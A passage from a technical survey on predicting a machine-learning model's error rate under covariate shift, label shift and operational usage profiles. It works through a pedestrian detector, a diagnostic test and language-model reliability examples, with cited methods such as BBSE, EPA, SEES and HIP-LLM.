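The combined estimate has no bias if either the weights or the loss model is exactly right. When both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, the flawed weights above, with 5 for night, give an estimated error rate of 4.35%. A loss model that is right for day and rain but predicts 10% at night instead of 12% gives 4.3%. Combining the two gives 4.8%, which is 0.1 points from the true rate.

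Lam and colleagues used this form in 2020, with kernel mean matching for the weights, and proved that it converges faster than the best known rate for kernel mean matching alone. The difference depends on how smoothly the outcome varies with the input. For one fairly rough relation between the two, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many cases with the combination, compared with 64 times as many with kernel mean matching alone.

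Those guarantees depended on particular estimators, but Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, allow any method for estimating the weights and the outcome. In their finite-sample bound, weight estimation contributes four times the product of the root-mean-square errors of those two estimates, and further terms depend on the sample sizes and the fitted model's flexibility. If each error shrinks as n^(−1/4), the product shrinks as n^(−1/2), the usual rate for an average. The bound requires bounded outcomes and estimates, and a model class that contains the true regression function. It applies to a predictor trained with the doubly robust loss, so it can't be used directly as an error margin when testing a fixed model.

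The method improves precision only to the extent that q can predict individual losses. Even a perfect loss model for the detector could predict only that a night frame has a 12% chance of error, but not which ones will have errors. With 1,000 randomly drawn reference frames and 400 operating frames, such a model would lower the standard error from 1.5 to 1.4 points. The reference data contain no snow frames, so q has to extrapolate to snow, with no residuals to correct it.

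### When only some reference cases have labels

Everything so far requires a label for every reference case. For selective labels, as with hospital tests that only some patients receive, Ulichney and Coston add a second weight. If D is 1 for a labelled case and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the probability that a training case with input x has a label, the operating risk becomes

R_op = E_tr[ w(X) · (D / π(X)) · ℓ ].

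Dividing each case's weight by its probability of being labelled requires that every kind of training case has some chance of being labelled and that, among cases with the same recorded input, being labelled is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose annotators labelled only 30 of the detector's 50 night frames. If they skipped frames at random, each labelled night frame gets a weight of 6 / 0.6 = 10 and the expected prediction is unchanged. But if they skipped the least legible frames, and those included four of the six night errors, the labelled night error rate is 2 in 30 and the prediction falls to 3.3%.

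Ulichney and Coston built a doubly robust estimator on this formula and tested it on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They estimated the error of a fixed model, trained on one hospital, at three others with different patient populations. In the first experiment they simulated the outcomes and the labelling, so they knew the true error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as labelling depended more strongly on patient features. Their estimator's advantage in total error was less consistent. The covariate-shift method did about as well at one hospital, the method that corrected only for selective labels did about as well at another, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

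The second experiment used real laboratory results, such as raised troponin, a marker of heart damage. The methods sometimes gave clearly different predictions, but nobody could tell which was right because patients without the test had no label. In further simulations, a hidden variable that affected both labelling and outcome increasingly biased every method tested, and so did a change in P(y|x).

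### What a representation must preserve

The ratio is easier to estimate in fewer dimensions, so one option is to compress each input x into a short representation R(x) and compute the weights from R(x) instead. The prediction stays correct if the average loss among cases with the same R(x) is the same in training and operation.

Jiao and colleagues use a condition called sufficiency, which means that once R(x) is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. Given covariate shift, this condition justifies weighting on R(x) alone when the model takes only R(x) as its input, as in their method. It may not be enough for testing a model that uses the full input. Suppose a dirty lens does not affect whether a pedestrian is present, but the detector errs on 30% of frames from dirty lenses and 1% of the rest. Dirty lenses account for 2% of training frames and 20% of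 operating frames. A representation that ignores dirt can be sufficient for the label, but if nothing else shifts, all its weights are 1. The estimated error rate is then 1.6%, when the true rate is 6.8%. Weighting on R(x) together with the detector's output would fix this, because the loss depends only on the output and the label.

When the condition holds, compression also makes the prediction more precise. Jiao and colleagues show that the variance of the weighted loss falls by

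E_tr[ ℓ² · Var(w(X) | R(X)) ],

so it falls most where the discarded details make the weights vary and the losses are large. In the street-lighting example, lit and unlit nights have weights of 2.2 and 40. If the detector errs on 12% of both, separate weights give a standard error of about 3.2 points for 1,000 randomly drawn frames. A single night weight of 6 gives 1.5.

The number of dimensions matters even more for estimating the ratio. For equally smooth functions, the proved upper bound on the trained predictor's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of cases, β measures smoothness and d is the number of dimensions. With β = 2, halving the bound requires about 23 times as many cases in 5 dimensions and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as many in 100. These rates assume that the weights have a finite upper bound and a positive lower bound,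 and that the learned representation is exactly sufficient.

Jiao and colleagues compared weighting in the learned representation with three variants of their method on six datasets, and it produced the most accurate models on all six. On the synthetic Moon data it reached 91.1%, compared with 84.8% for the same representation without weights and 81.6% with weights from the original inputs. It did less well against other adaptation methods on Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources. When all methods started from a pretrained image network, it scored 85.9% on the Amazon photographs, compared with 95.8% for ordinary training. These experiments did not measure how well the weights predict a fixed model's error rate, and good training results are weak evidence of that.

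### Matching selected statistics

If prediction requires only that certain averages be right, one can match those averages and leave the rest of the ratio alone. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, choose statistics Φ(x) and look for weights that give the reference data the same average statistics as the operating sample. Many sets of weights can do this. Their method, EPA, picks the one closest to equal weights in KL divergence, which has the form

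weight of case i ∝ exp( ξ · Φ(x_i) ).

The vector ξ minimises a convex function. It has one entry per statistic, so the size of the minimisation problem depends on the number of statistics, not the number of cases.

The accuracy of the prediction depends on which statistics are matched. Amoukou and colleagues give the example of a reweighted sample split equally between −1 and 1 and an operating sample split equally between −2 and 2. The means match, but a model that errs only above 1.5 would have an error rate of zero on the first and 50% on the second. They prove that the statistics are sufficient if weighted sums of them, plus a constant, can reproduce every pattern of disagreement between two models in the class under study. That leaves the combined error, on both distributions, of the best single model in the class, which can't be measured without operating labels. For decision trees,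 exact matching would require a statistic for every possible leaf, so in practice they divide each feature and the model's output into ten bins and match the share of the sample in each. This doesn't match combinations of features, so the shares of older patients and of smokers can both be right while the share of older smokers is wrong.

Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA on three tabular datasets, covering income, credit and health, with 292 shifts made by splitting the data on one feature at a time. They predicted the mean absolute difference between a boosted-tree model's probabilities and the true labels. Where that error rose most, by 0.11 to 0.21, EPA's predictions were off by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.026 for predictions using weights from a domain classifier and 0.111 for those using kernel mean matching. They ran kernel mean matching only with a linear kernel, which matches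 only feature means, so its result is weak evidence about richer kernels. For smaller increases, SEES-C, a method that fits the ratio over a few features and the label, was slightly more accurate than EPA, off by 0.012 compared with 0.014.

They also used US census data from different states and years. Where the error rose by 0.24 to 0.34, EPA's predictions were off by 0.055 and the domain classifier's by 0.167. In another experiment, they split the three tabular datasets as before but also resampled the labels to make the positive class 20% of the source data and 50% of the target data. This changes P(y|x) as well as P(x), which breaks the covariate-shift assumption. Where the error rose most, EPA's predictions were off by 0.064, about seven times as much as with the feature splits alone, and the domain classifier's were off by 0.249.

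## Estimating changed class frequencies

The weights in the previous section depended on the inputs. Under label shift, where only the class frequencies change, the weight depends on the label alone:

w(y) = P_op(y) / P_tr(y).

The reference labels give P_tr(y), but the operating sample has no labels. An assessor can still estimate P_op(y) from the model's predictions on that sample, because the reference data show how often the model mistakes one class for another. Researchers call this task quantification.

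### Prevalence from the share of positive results

A hypothetical diagnostic test is positive for 90% of people with a disease (sensitivity 0.9) and negative for 80% of people without it (specificity 0.8). In the reference data, 10% of people have the disease and 27% of results are positive. In operation, the prevalence rises to 30%, so the share of positive results rises to 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 41%.

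The assessor sees only the 41%, which overstates the prevalence because it includes false positives. If π is the unknown prevalence, then

0.41 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π), so π = (0.41 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.30.

The importance weights are therefore 3 for people with the disease and 0.78 for people without it. The shift affects some metrics more than others.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
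| Accuracy | 81% | 83% |
| Positive results that are correct | 33% | 66% |
| Negative results that are correct | 99% | 95% |

*Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) writes accuracy as the true positive rate times the frequency of positives, plus the true negative rate times the frequency of negatives. Label shift changes neither rate, so the change in accuracy is the true positive rate minus the true negative rate, times the change in prevalence. If the rates are equal, accuracy stays the same. If they are 0.9 and 0.8 and prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points. But a clinic that treats everyone who tests positive would see the share of treated patients who are healthy fall from two-thirds to about one-third, and a clinic that sends home everyone who tests negative would miss 30 cases per 1,000 people instead of 10.

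The prediction's precision also depends on the metric. With 1,000 reference cases, 100 of them with the disease, and 1,000 operating results, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points for the prevalence, 1.3 for accuracy and 3.8 for the share of positive results that are correct.

### Black-box shift estimation

For several classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each predicted class i:

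P_op(ŷ = i) = Σ_j P_tr(ŷ = i | y = j) · P_op(y = j).

The left side comes from the operating sample. The probabilities on the right form the confusion matrix, which comes from the reference data, so the assessor can solve for the class frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola named this method black-box shift estimation (BBSE) in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). It requires label shift, training examples of every class that occurs in operation, and an invertible confusion matrix. It still works if the model is biased or badly calibrated, and the assessor needs nothing from the model except its outputs.

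The idea is older than the name. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes BBSE as a rediscovery of "adjusted classify and count", a method from 2008, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge a forerunner in epidemiology from 1966. What they added was a proof that the estimates converge, with a bound on the error. For k classes, n reference cases and m operating cases, the squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most

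(C / σ²) · ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m ),

where C is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies of predicted and true classes. If the model cannot tell two classes apart at all, σ is zero and the equations have no unique solution.

A nearly singular matrix is almost as bad. For the diagnostic test, σ is 0.085, and a perfect test would reach 0.1, the frequency of the rarer class. For a test with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.5, σ is 0.014. Estimating the prevalence with this weaker test means dividing by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 instead of by 0.7, which multiplies the sampling error in the share of positives by ten. With 1,000 operating results, that error alone gives the prevalence estimate a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the better test. The estimate can be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set the weight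 to zero.

Suggested remedies for a singular matrix are to use the model's probabilities instead of its predicted classes, merge the classes it confuses, or use a pseudo-inverse. After merging, the separate frequencies of those classes can't be estimated, and the predicted error rate is reliable only if the model does about equally well on each of them or their proportions stay the same.

### Expectation maximisation

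A method that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002 uses the model's probabilities case by case. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe its two alternating steps. The first adjusts the model's probabilities to the current estimate π of the class frequencies:

p(y|x) = [π(y) / P_tr(y)] · p_tr(y|x) / Σ_j [π(j) / P_tr(j)] · p_tr(j|x).

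The second step averages the adjusted probabilities over the operating sample to get a new π. The two steps repeat until π stops changing.

For the diagnostic test, the probability of disease at the training prevalence is 33% after a positive result and 1.4% after a negative one. With 41% of results positive, the average probability is 14.5%. Adjusting the probabilities to a prevalence of 14.5% and averaging again gives 18.9%, the next round gives 22.7%, and the estimate converges to 30%.

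Those probabilities have to be right. If a model gives 50% instead of 33% after each positive result, the procedure settles at 39%. BBSE would still return 30%, because it only counts results and corrects the counts with measured error rates. According to Zhang and colleagues, expectation maximisation needs complete calibration: the output for every class, not just the most likely one, must equal its true probability given the input. Neural networks are often overconfident, so assessors first recalibrate them on reference data. Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that expectation maximisation consistently beat BBSE after suitable recalibration.

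Zhang and colleagues' method, LEIP, needs less. It counts the predicted classes of the cases the model is most confident about, then works through the others in order of confidence, updating the class frequencies after each one. They report that it consistently beat expectation maximisation on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). But LEIP assumes that the model is accurate and is confident about most cases. On the diagnostic test it would return a prevalence of zero, because at the training prevalence even a person with a positive result is more likely to be healthy.

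For small samples, *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) puts a prior distribution on the class frequencies, which in effect adds a few imaginary cases to each class in the averaging step. The paper also gives a version that updates the estimate as cases arrive.

### Efficient estimates and continuous outcomes

Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, look for the estimate with the smallest possible standard error. They estimate an average outcome by giving each case a value b(x), chosen so that the values for cases with the same true outcome average to that outcome. With disease coded as 1 and no disease as 0, the values for the diagnostic test are 1.14 for a positive result and −0.29 for a negative one. These average 1 among people with the disease and 0 among people without it. Over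 the operating sample the average is 0.41 × 1.14 − 0.59 × 0.29 = 0.30, the same prevalence as before.

The full estimate adds a correction from the reference data:

(1/m) Σ_j b(x'_j) + (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(y_i) [ y_i − b(x_i) ].

This estimate has the same form as the doubly robust estimate in the previous section, but the weights depend on the label. A test with only two possible results allows only one choice of b, so the method gains nothing over solving the equation. Richer inputs allow many choices, and the method is designed to find the one with the lowest variance. In simulations with 500 cases, its mean squared error for the average outcome was 7% to 8% higher than that of an estimator using the true weights. For two earlier methods that relied on a wrong guess of the weights, the error was 37% to 38% higher than that of the estimator using the true weights.

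Lee and colleagues also used labelled images from 2013 to estimate how many of 329,832 underwater images from 2014 showed plankton. Their estimate was 39,152, with a 95% interval 433 images wide, compared with 8,466 for prediction-powered inference, an earlier method. They did not compare the estimates with a true count. Their interval is too narrow to express the uncertainty about the underlying rate, because even if experts had labelled every 2014 image correctly, the usual interval for that rate would be equivalent to about 730 images.

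When the outcome is continuous, such as a temperature or a price, there is no finite confusion matrix. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, derive an integral equation for the weight function instead:

P_op(x) / P_tr(x) = ∫ w(y) P_tr(y|x) dy.

The left side is the ratio of input densities, and the unknown w(y) is inside the integral. Averaging over y smooths out detail in w, so recovering that detail magnifies errors, much as inverting a nearly singular matrix does. For example, a thermometer's readings might have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A ripple in the distribution of true temperatures that repeats every 2 degrees would then shrink to 0.7% of its height in the distribution of readings, and recovering it would multiply any error at that scale by about 140.

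To limit this, Liu and Guo penalise weight functions that vary too much. They prove that the error of the estimated function shrinks in proportion to n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where n is the number of cases and ι measures the regularity of the true weight function. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate under the same assumptions. With ι = 1, halving the error requires 16 times as many cases.

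One average is easier to estimate than the whole function. Lee and colleagues estimated the mean November and December temperature in Szeged, Hungary, from humidity, using the other ten months as labelled data. Both of their estimates were about 4.1 degrees, with 95% intervals roughly half a degree wide, while weighting by an arbitrary guess gave 5.5. The method assumes that days with the same temperature have the same humidity distribution in every season. If 5-degree days are damper in November than in March, the estimate is biased, and the interval does not account for that error.

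### When the test itself changes

The diagnostic test can fail in the same way. Suppose the prevalence rises to 30% as before, but specificity also falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Then 48% of results are positive (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70). An assessor who still uses the old specificity infers a prevalence of 40%, from (0.48 − 0.2) / 0.7, and predicts that accuracy has risen 3 points to 84%, when it has fallen 5 points to 76%. The assessor also predicts that 75% of positive results are correct, but only 56% are.

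The assessor cannot detect this error from the positive results alone, because any share between 20% and 90% corresponds to some prevalence. A larger operating sample would only make the assessor more confident in the 40% figure.

A new class causes a similar error. If 30% of the people tested have the original disease and another 10% have a different illness that makes the test positive 60% of the time, the equation gives a prevalence of 36% for the original disease. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) adapts expectation maximisation to this case by treating the new class's frequency as one more unknown. The method still needs an assumption about how the inputs of the new class relate to those of the known ones.

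### Sparse joint shift

Sometimes the assessor has recorded the cause of a change within a class. Suppose a test's specificity is 0.9 for younger people and 0.5 for older people, while its sensitivity is 0.9 for both. If older people make up a quarter of the healthy reference cases and half of the healthy operating cases, the overall specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.7, although the test performs as before within each age group.

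The assessor can then solve for the prevalence in each group separately. Of 1,000 people in operation, 400 are younger and 20% of their results are positive, which gives a prevalence of 12.5%. The other 600 are older and 66.7% of their results are positive, which gives 41.7%. The two groups together have 300 cases, or 30%, and the predicted accuracy matches the true accuracy of 76%. However, estimating each group separately is less precise. The test separates sick from healthy people less well in the older group, so sampling error in those 600 results alone gives the group's estimated prevalence a standard error of 4.8 percentage points.

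Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this sparse joint shift. The joint distribution of the label and a few "shifted" features may change, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those few stays the same. With no shifted features, this is label shift. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, proves that if the assumption holds for one set of shifted features, it also holds for any larger set containing them. Adding sex to age as a shifted feature is therefore safe in principle, but it divides the data further. If every feature may shift, the assumption places no limit on how the distribution can change, and the operating sample cannot determine the accuracy.

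Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, works even if the assessor doesn't know which features shifted. It searches for weights that depend only on the label and at most a few features, and that make the reference inputs match the operating inputs. These weights are unique only if, for every small set of features that could be taken as shifted, the remaining features still distinguish the classes when that set is held fixed.

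A simulated shift in COVID-19 data raised the share of positive cases from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, BBSE 26.3 and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, 1.6. SEES's advantage is unsurprising because the shift exactly fitted its assumption. On real differences between US states or between years, in three datasets, the typical error was 1.7 to 2.9 points for SEES's version for continuous features, 2.1 to 5.2 for BBSE and 3.4 to 5.2 for KLIEP. The version for discrete features was slightly worse than BBSE on the insurance data, and both versions were slightly worse than BBSE under pure label shift.

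Tasche later found inconsistencies in both fitting procedures that could keep them from reaching the best solution. Even so, the continuous version did slightly better than Entropic Projection Alignment in cases where the model's error rose only a little.

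## Specifying the operating distribution from domain knowledge

The methods in the last two sections relied on a sample of operating cases. Before a system enters service there may be no such sample, so people have to specify the distribution from what they know about how the system will be used. Software engineers call such a distribution an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". He wanted developers to divide their effort among a program's functions according to how much people would use them.

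An operational profile lists the kinds of demand a system will receive and gives each one a frequency. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to do its job, such as one camera frame for the pedestrian detector. If p_k is the frequency of kind k and λ_k is the failure rate on that kind, the probability that the next demand fails is

P(failure) = Σ_k p_k λ_k.

For the detector, this is the sum over day, rain and night that gave 4.9%.

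The formula groups the terms of a much longer sum over single inputs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, starts from a fixed, deterministic program, for which each input either causes a failure or does not. The failure probability is the total operating probability of the inputs that cause failures. After grouping, λ_k is the probability that an input of kind k causes a failure, and it depends on which inputs of that kind occur in operation. Tests measure λ_k correctly only if they sample inputs within each kind the way they occur in operation.

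### Conditions without frequencies

An operational design domain is the range of conditions in which developers intend a system to work. It doesn't include how often each condition occurs, so it isn't enough to predict the error rate. The detector's domain might include day, rain and night on paved roads and exclude snow. The training and operating mixes both fall within that domain, but the error rate is 2.0% on the first and 4.9% on the second. A fleet that drives only by day would also fall within it, with an error rate of 1%, as would a delivery service that drives only at night, with an error rate of 12%.

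A design domain is still useful for prediction because it lists the conditions that the reference data must include. If the data cover all of them, the operating error rate lies between the lowest and highest rates for the listed conditions. Narrowing that range requires knowing how often each condition occurs in operation.

### Choosing the kinds of demand

The kinds of demand should differ in how hard they are for the system. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) divide demands into separate subdomains in which every demand is equally likely to be difficult. For agents built on large language models, they suggest dividing by features such as task type, input difficulty and whether evidence is available.

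Unlit roads account for a tenth of the detector's night frames in training and two-thirds in operation. Suppose the detector errs on 10% of lit night frames and 30% of unlit ones. Its average error on night frames in training is 12%, as before, and a profile with a single night category predicts an overall error of 4.9%. A profile that lists lit and unlit night frames separately predicts 8.3%, which is correct. Dividing the night frames into seven categories by day of the week would not change the prediction unless the detector does worse on some days.

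Finer categories need more test data. The 1,000 reference frames include about five from unlit roads, and a 30% error rate measured on five frames has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Because a fifth of operating frames come from unlit roads, this alone gives the prediction a standard error of 4 percentage points.

Someone must also be able to assign a demand to its category without knowing the right answer. Tunctürk and colleagues tested agents that read official hazard statements for chemicals, and divided the chemicals by whether the official record has one statement or several. This works for test cases, but nobody could sort a log of new requests this way, because the number of statements is part of the answer. They suggest using a substitute for logs, such as the size of the molecule. The categories also need the same boundaries in the profile and in the reference data.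 If the carmaker's traffic analysts count a rainy night as rain and its test team counts it as night, the carmaker will multiply each error rate by the wrong frequency.

### Where the frequencies come from

Usage logs are the most direct source. When a product is new, developers often start from how customers used earlier versions, estimate the use of new features, and check the result with customers. For the detector, the carmaker could take the times and places of journeys from cars already on the road in that country, then add weather records. It could also simulate a year of typical routes, or ask fleet managers how much of their fleets' driving happens after dark.

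Logs from a similar system may not reflect how the new system will be used. For example, if older cars had no pedestrian warning, their drivers may have avoided dark country roads that drivers of new cars with one will take. Logs from a pilot project tend to overrepresent the places and hours that suited the test team.

For language models, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive usage data available. Developers can instead simulate deployment by using a new model to replay earlier conversations, as a later section describes.

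### Profiles for image classifiers

A profile with three weather categories is coarse for an image classifier. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the whole input space into small cells and treats each cell as a kind of demand. This requires a frequency and a failure rate for every cell.

They illustrate this with a classifier that labels points on a unit square. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they choose cells with sides of 0.004, small enough that each should contain only one true label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They then use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump over each data point and adds the bumps together. They estimate each cell's frequency by multiplying the density at its centre by its area.

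To estimate the failure rate in a cell, Zhao and colleagues draw random inputs from the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. This resembles a robustness test, which measures whether small changes to an input change the classifier's answer. But they compare each answer with the true label, because a classifier that answers "dog" for every picture is perfectly robust even though most of its answers are wrong.

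Each cell contributes its frequency times its failure rate. If the estimates of p and λ for a cell are independent, the variance of their product is

E[λ]² Var(p) + E[p]² Var(λ) + Var(p) Var(λ).

The total variance is the sum over cells, again assuming independence. For the detector, with the 1,000 reference frames and a profile estimated from 400 operating frames, the formula gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, almost all of it from uncertainty in the error rates. The independence assumption cannot be exactly true, because the frequencies add up to 100%, so overestimating one means underestimating others. This makes little difference here, since uncertainty about the frequencies alone contributes 0.29 points with the assumption and 0.24 without it.

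Two other assumptions are more serious. Zhao and colleagues estimate the profile from the existing dataset, which assumes that the dataset is a random sample of operational data. They acknowledge that developers often break this assumption by balancing training data across classes. If the carmaker estimated its profile from the training frames, it would get a night share of 5% and predict an error rate of 2.0%.

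The other problem is cells that contain no data. Zhao and colleagues label such a cell by taking a vote among the classifier's predictions for random points in it. If the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the vote gives the wrong label and the estimated failure rate there is zero. To rule this out, they assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, which is hardest to justify where data are missing.

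Zhao and colleagues' case studies exposed two practical obstacles, the shortage of labelled data and the number of cells. Dividing each pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image into two ranges would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. They describe their solutions as preliminary. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) revised the method to make it more scalable in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, and tried it on benchmark datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They also derived requirements for a vehicle's classifier from safety targets for the whole vehicle, so that an engineer can compare the classifier's estimated failure probability with a limit.

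### How a wrong frequency changes the prediction

Suppose the failure rates are right and the profile is wrong. If p̂_k is the frequency in the profile and p_k the true one, the error in the prediction is

Σ_k (p̂_k − p_k) λ_k.

An expert who expects 70% day, 20% rain and 10% night predicts 2.7% for the detector instead of 4.9%. Raising the share of day by 20 points adds 0.2 percentage points to the prediction, and lowering the share of night by 20 points subtracts 2.4.

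Because the frequency errors add up to zero, they affect the prediction only through the differences between failure rates. The expert moved 20 points of the mix from night to day, where the failure rate is 11 points lower, which changed the prediction by 0.20 × 11 = 2.2 points. Moving the same 20 points from rain to day would have changed it by 0.6 points. An assessor with little time should therefore look most closely at the frequencies of the kinds whose failure rates are furthest from the rest.

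Errors in the failure rates can add to errors in the frequencies. If the night error rate in operation is really 20%, as in the earlier example of country roads, the true figure is 7.3% and the expert's 2.7% is too low by 4.6 points. The wrong frequencies account for 3.8 of those points and the wrong night rate for 0.8. With the correct frequencies, the wrong night rate would have lowered the prediction by 2.4 points, so underestimating the night share also makes the prediction less sensitive to bad night data. An assessor who checks how much the prediction depends on the night error rate would be falsely reassured.

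### Small logs and the imprecise Dirichlet interval

A short log gives only a rough idea of the frequencies, and a Bayesian estimate from it depends noticeably on the prior, that is, on the imaginary cases added to the log. The imprecise Dirichlet model fixes only the number of imaginary cases, s, and lets them fall into any category. As Tunctürk and colleagues write it, if m_k of M logged demands belong to kind k, the expected frequency lies between

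m_k / (s + M) and (m_k + s) / (s + M).

The lower limit is calculated by assigning all the imaginary cases to other categories, and the upper limit by assigning them all to this one. With 5 night frames in a log of 50 and s = 2, the night share is between 5/52 (9.6%) and 7/52 (13.5%). If rain stays at 20% and day makes up the rest, the detector's predicted error rate is between 2.7% and 3.1%.

This range is too narrow to serve as a margin of error. It covers the posterior means that different priors give for this log, but another 50 frames might have included 2 night frames, or 9. To include this sampling error, one can compute the 95% interval for the night share under each prior and take the lowest and highest limits. The night share then ranges from about 3% to 24%, and the predicted error rate from 1.9% to 4.2%.

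The omission gets worse as the log grows. The width of the imprecise Dirichlet interval is s / (s + M), so it shrinks roughly as 1/M, while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√M. If 500 of 5,000 frames are night frames, the interval is 0.04 percentage points wide and the standard error of the night share is 0.42 percentage points, about ten times as large.

Both ranges also miss the detector's true error rate of 4.9%. If 30% of operating frames come from the night, fewer than one random log in 1,000 would contain five or fewer night frames. Such a log was probably collected under unrepresentative conditions, such as a pilot project run in office hours. No interval calculated from the log alone allows for that, and the log would appear to confirm the expert's guess of 10%.

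### Language models under different mixes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply operational profiles to language models with a method called HIP-LLM. It arranges tasks in a hierarchy, such as Python and data-science problems within coding, and gives each level its own frequencies of use. Tasks in the same domain share a prior, so having many results on one kind of coding task makes the estimate for another more precise. The assessor specifies ranges for the prior instead of exact values, and HIP-LLM returns a range of results.

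Their data include results for four models, all since superseded, on two reading tests. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. The last two columns of the table below are weighted averages of the measured accuracies.

| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 83.8% | 62.3% |
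| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 82.0% | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88.3% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% |

GPT-4o's accuracy falls by more than 21 points between the two mixes, and Haiku's by less than 2. Sonnet is the most accurate of the four models on the mix with mostly BoolQ questions, and Haiku is the most accurate on the other. GPT-4o is the most accurate only if BoolQ supplies more than about 97% of the questions.

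The difference grows when a user needs several correct answers in a row. HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability of no failures over a stated number of future tasks. For independent tasks, this is the success rate raised to the power of the number of tasks. GPT-4o would answer ten questions in a row correctly 17% of the time on the mostly-BoolQ mix and 0.9% of the time on the other. Independence is plausible when each task starts in a new chat, but it does not hold for long conversations or for agents whose later steps build on earlier ones.

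The 55.2% figure needs some caution because the paper is inconsistent about it. The discussion of changing profiles relies on that figure, but another passage ranks GPT-4o just behind Sonnet overall. Weighting the measured accuracies by the paper's own frequencies would put GPT-4o last at about 68%, compared with 81% for Sonnet.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues based those frequencies on the sizes of the test datasets rather than on measured use, which makes coding 15% of the work. They state that this method is unsuitable for real deployments. For a programmer who spends 90% of their requests on coding, Sonnet's figure from the same test results is 52%.

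They also simulated data from a system whose true success rate was 58.6%. With up to 1,000 tests per kind of task, a simple Bayesian estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points with the true profile, 1.2 with a profile that had errors of up to 20% in each frequency, and 1.3 with frequencies taken from dataset sizes. With ten times as many tests, the estimate was off by 0.7 points with the true profile, 0.3 with the inaccurate profile, and 0.5 with the dataset sizes. Differences this small could come from chance in the simulated test results, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a more accurate profile improves the estimate.

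### Voting agents and a declared profile

Tunctürk and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to systems in which several models answer the same request and a majority vote decides. The models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed each substance's hazard statements. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with one statement and 80% concern substances with several. They chose these frequencies without a usage log, so they did not use the imprecise Dirichlet interval.

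None of the three models failed on substances with one statement. On the other substances, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, in 30 of 70. Qwen's measured failure rate is therefore 34% under the chosen profile and would be 9% if the two frequencies were swapped. When Tunctürk and colleagues varied the share of single-statement substances from 5% to 35%, the range for the voting system's failure probability widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

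Under the chosen profile, the calculated failure probability was 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote and 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. The vote protected against the weakest model but did not clearly improve on the best model.

The evidence behind these ranges is thin. Tunctürk and colleagues tested nine substances, which they did not choose at random, and submitted each one ten times to each model. Repeated runs on one substance are not independent. All of Gemini's failures, for example, came from a single substance. The three models failed on zero, one and three of the seven substances with several statements. Counting substances instead of runs widens the ranges to 4.8%–40.7% for the vote and 0.4%–33.5% for GPT-5-mini, which overlap too much to distinguish the two.

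All three models had perfect records on single-statement substances, with about 20 runs each, but the upper limit of the estimated failure probability was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini and 13.7% for Qwen. Qwen's limit is higher because the shared prior also takes into account its failures on the other substances. Sharing information this way is reasonable if a model that does badly on one kind of task tends to do badly on the other, but nine substances are too few to check this well.

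### Why reliability depends on the user

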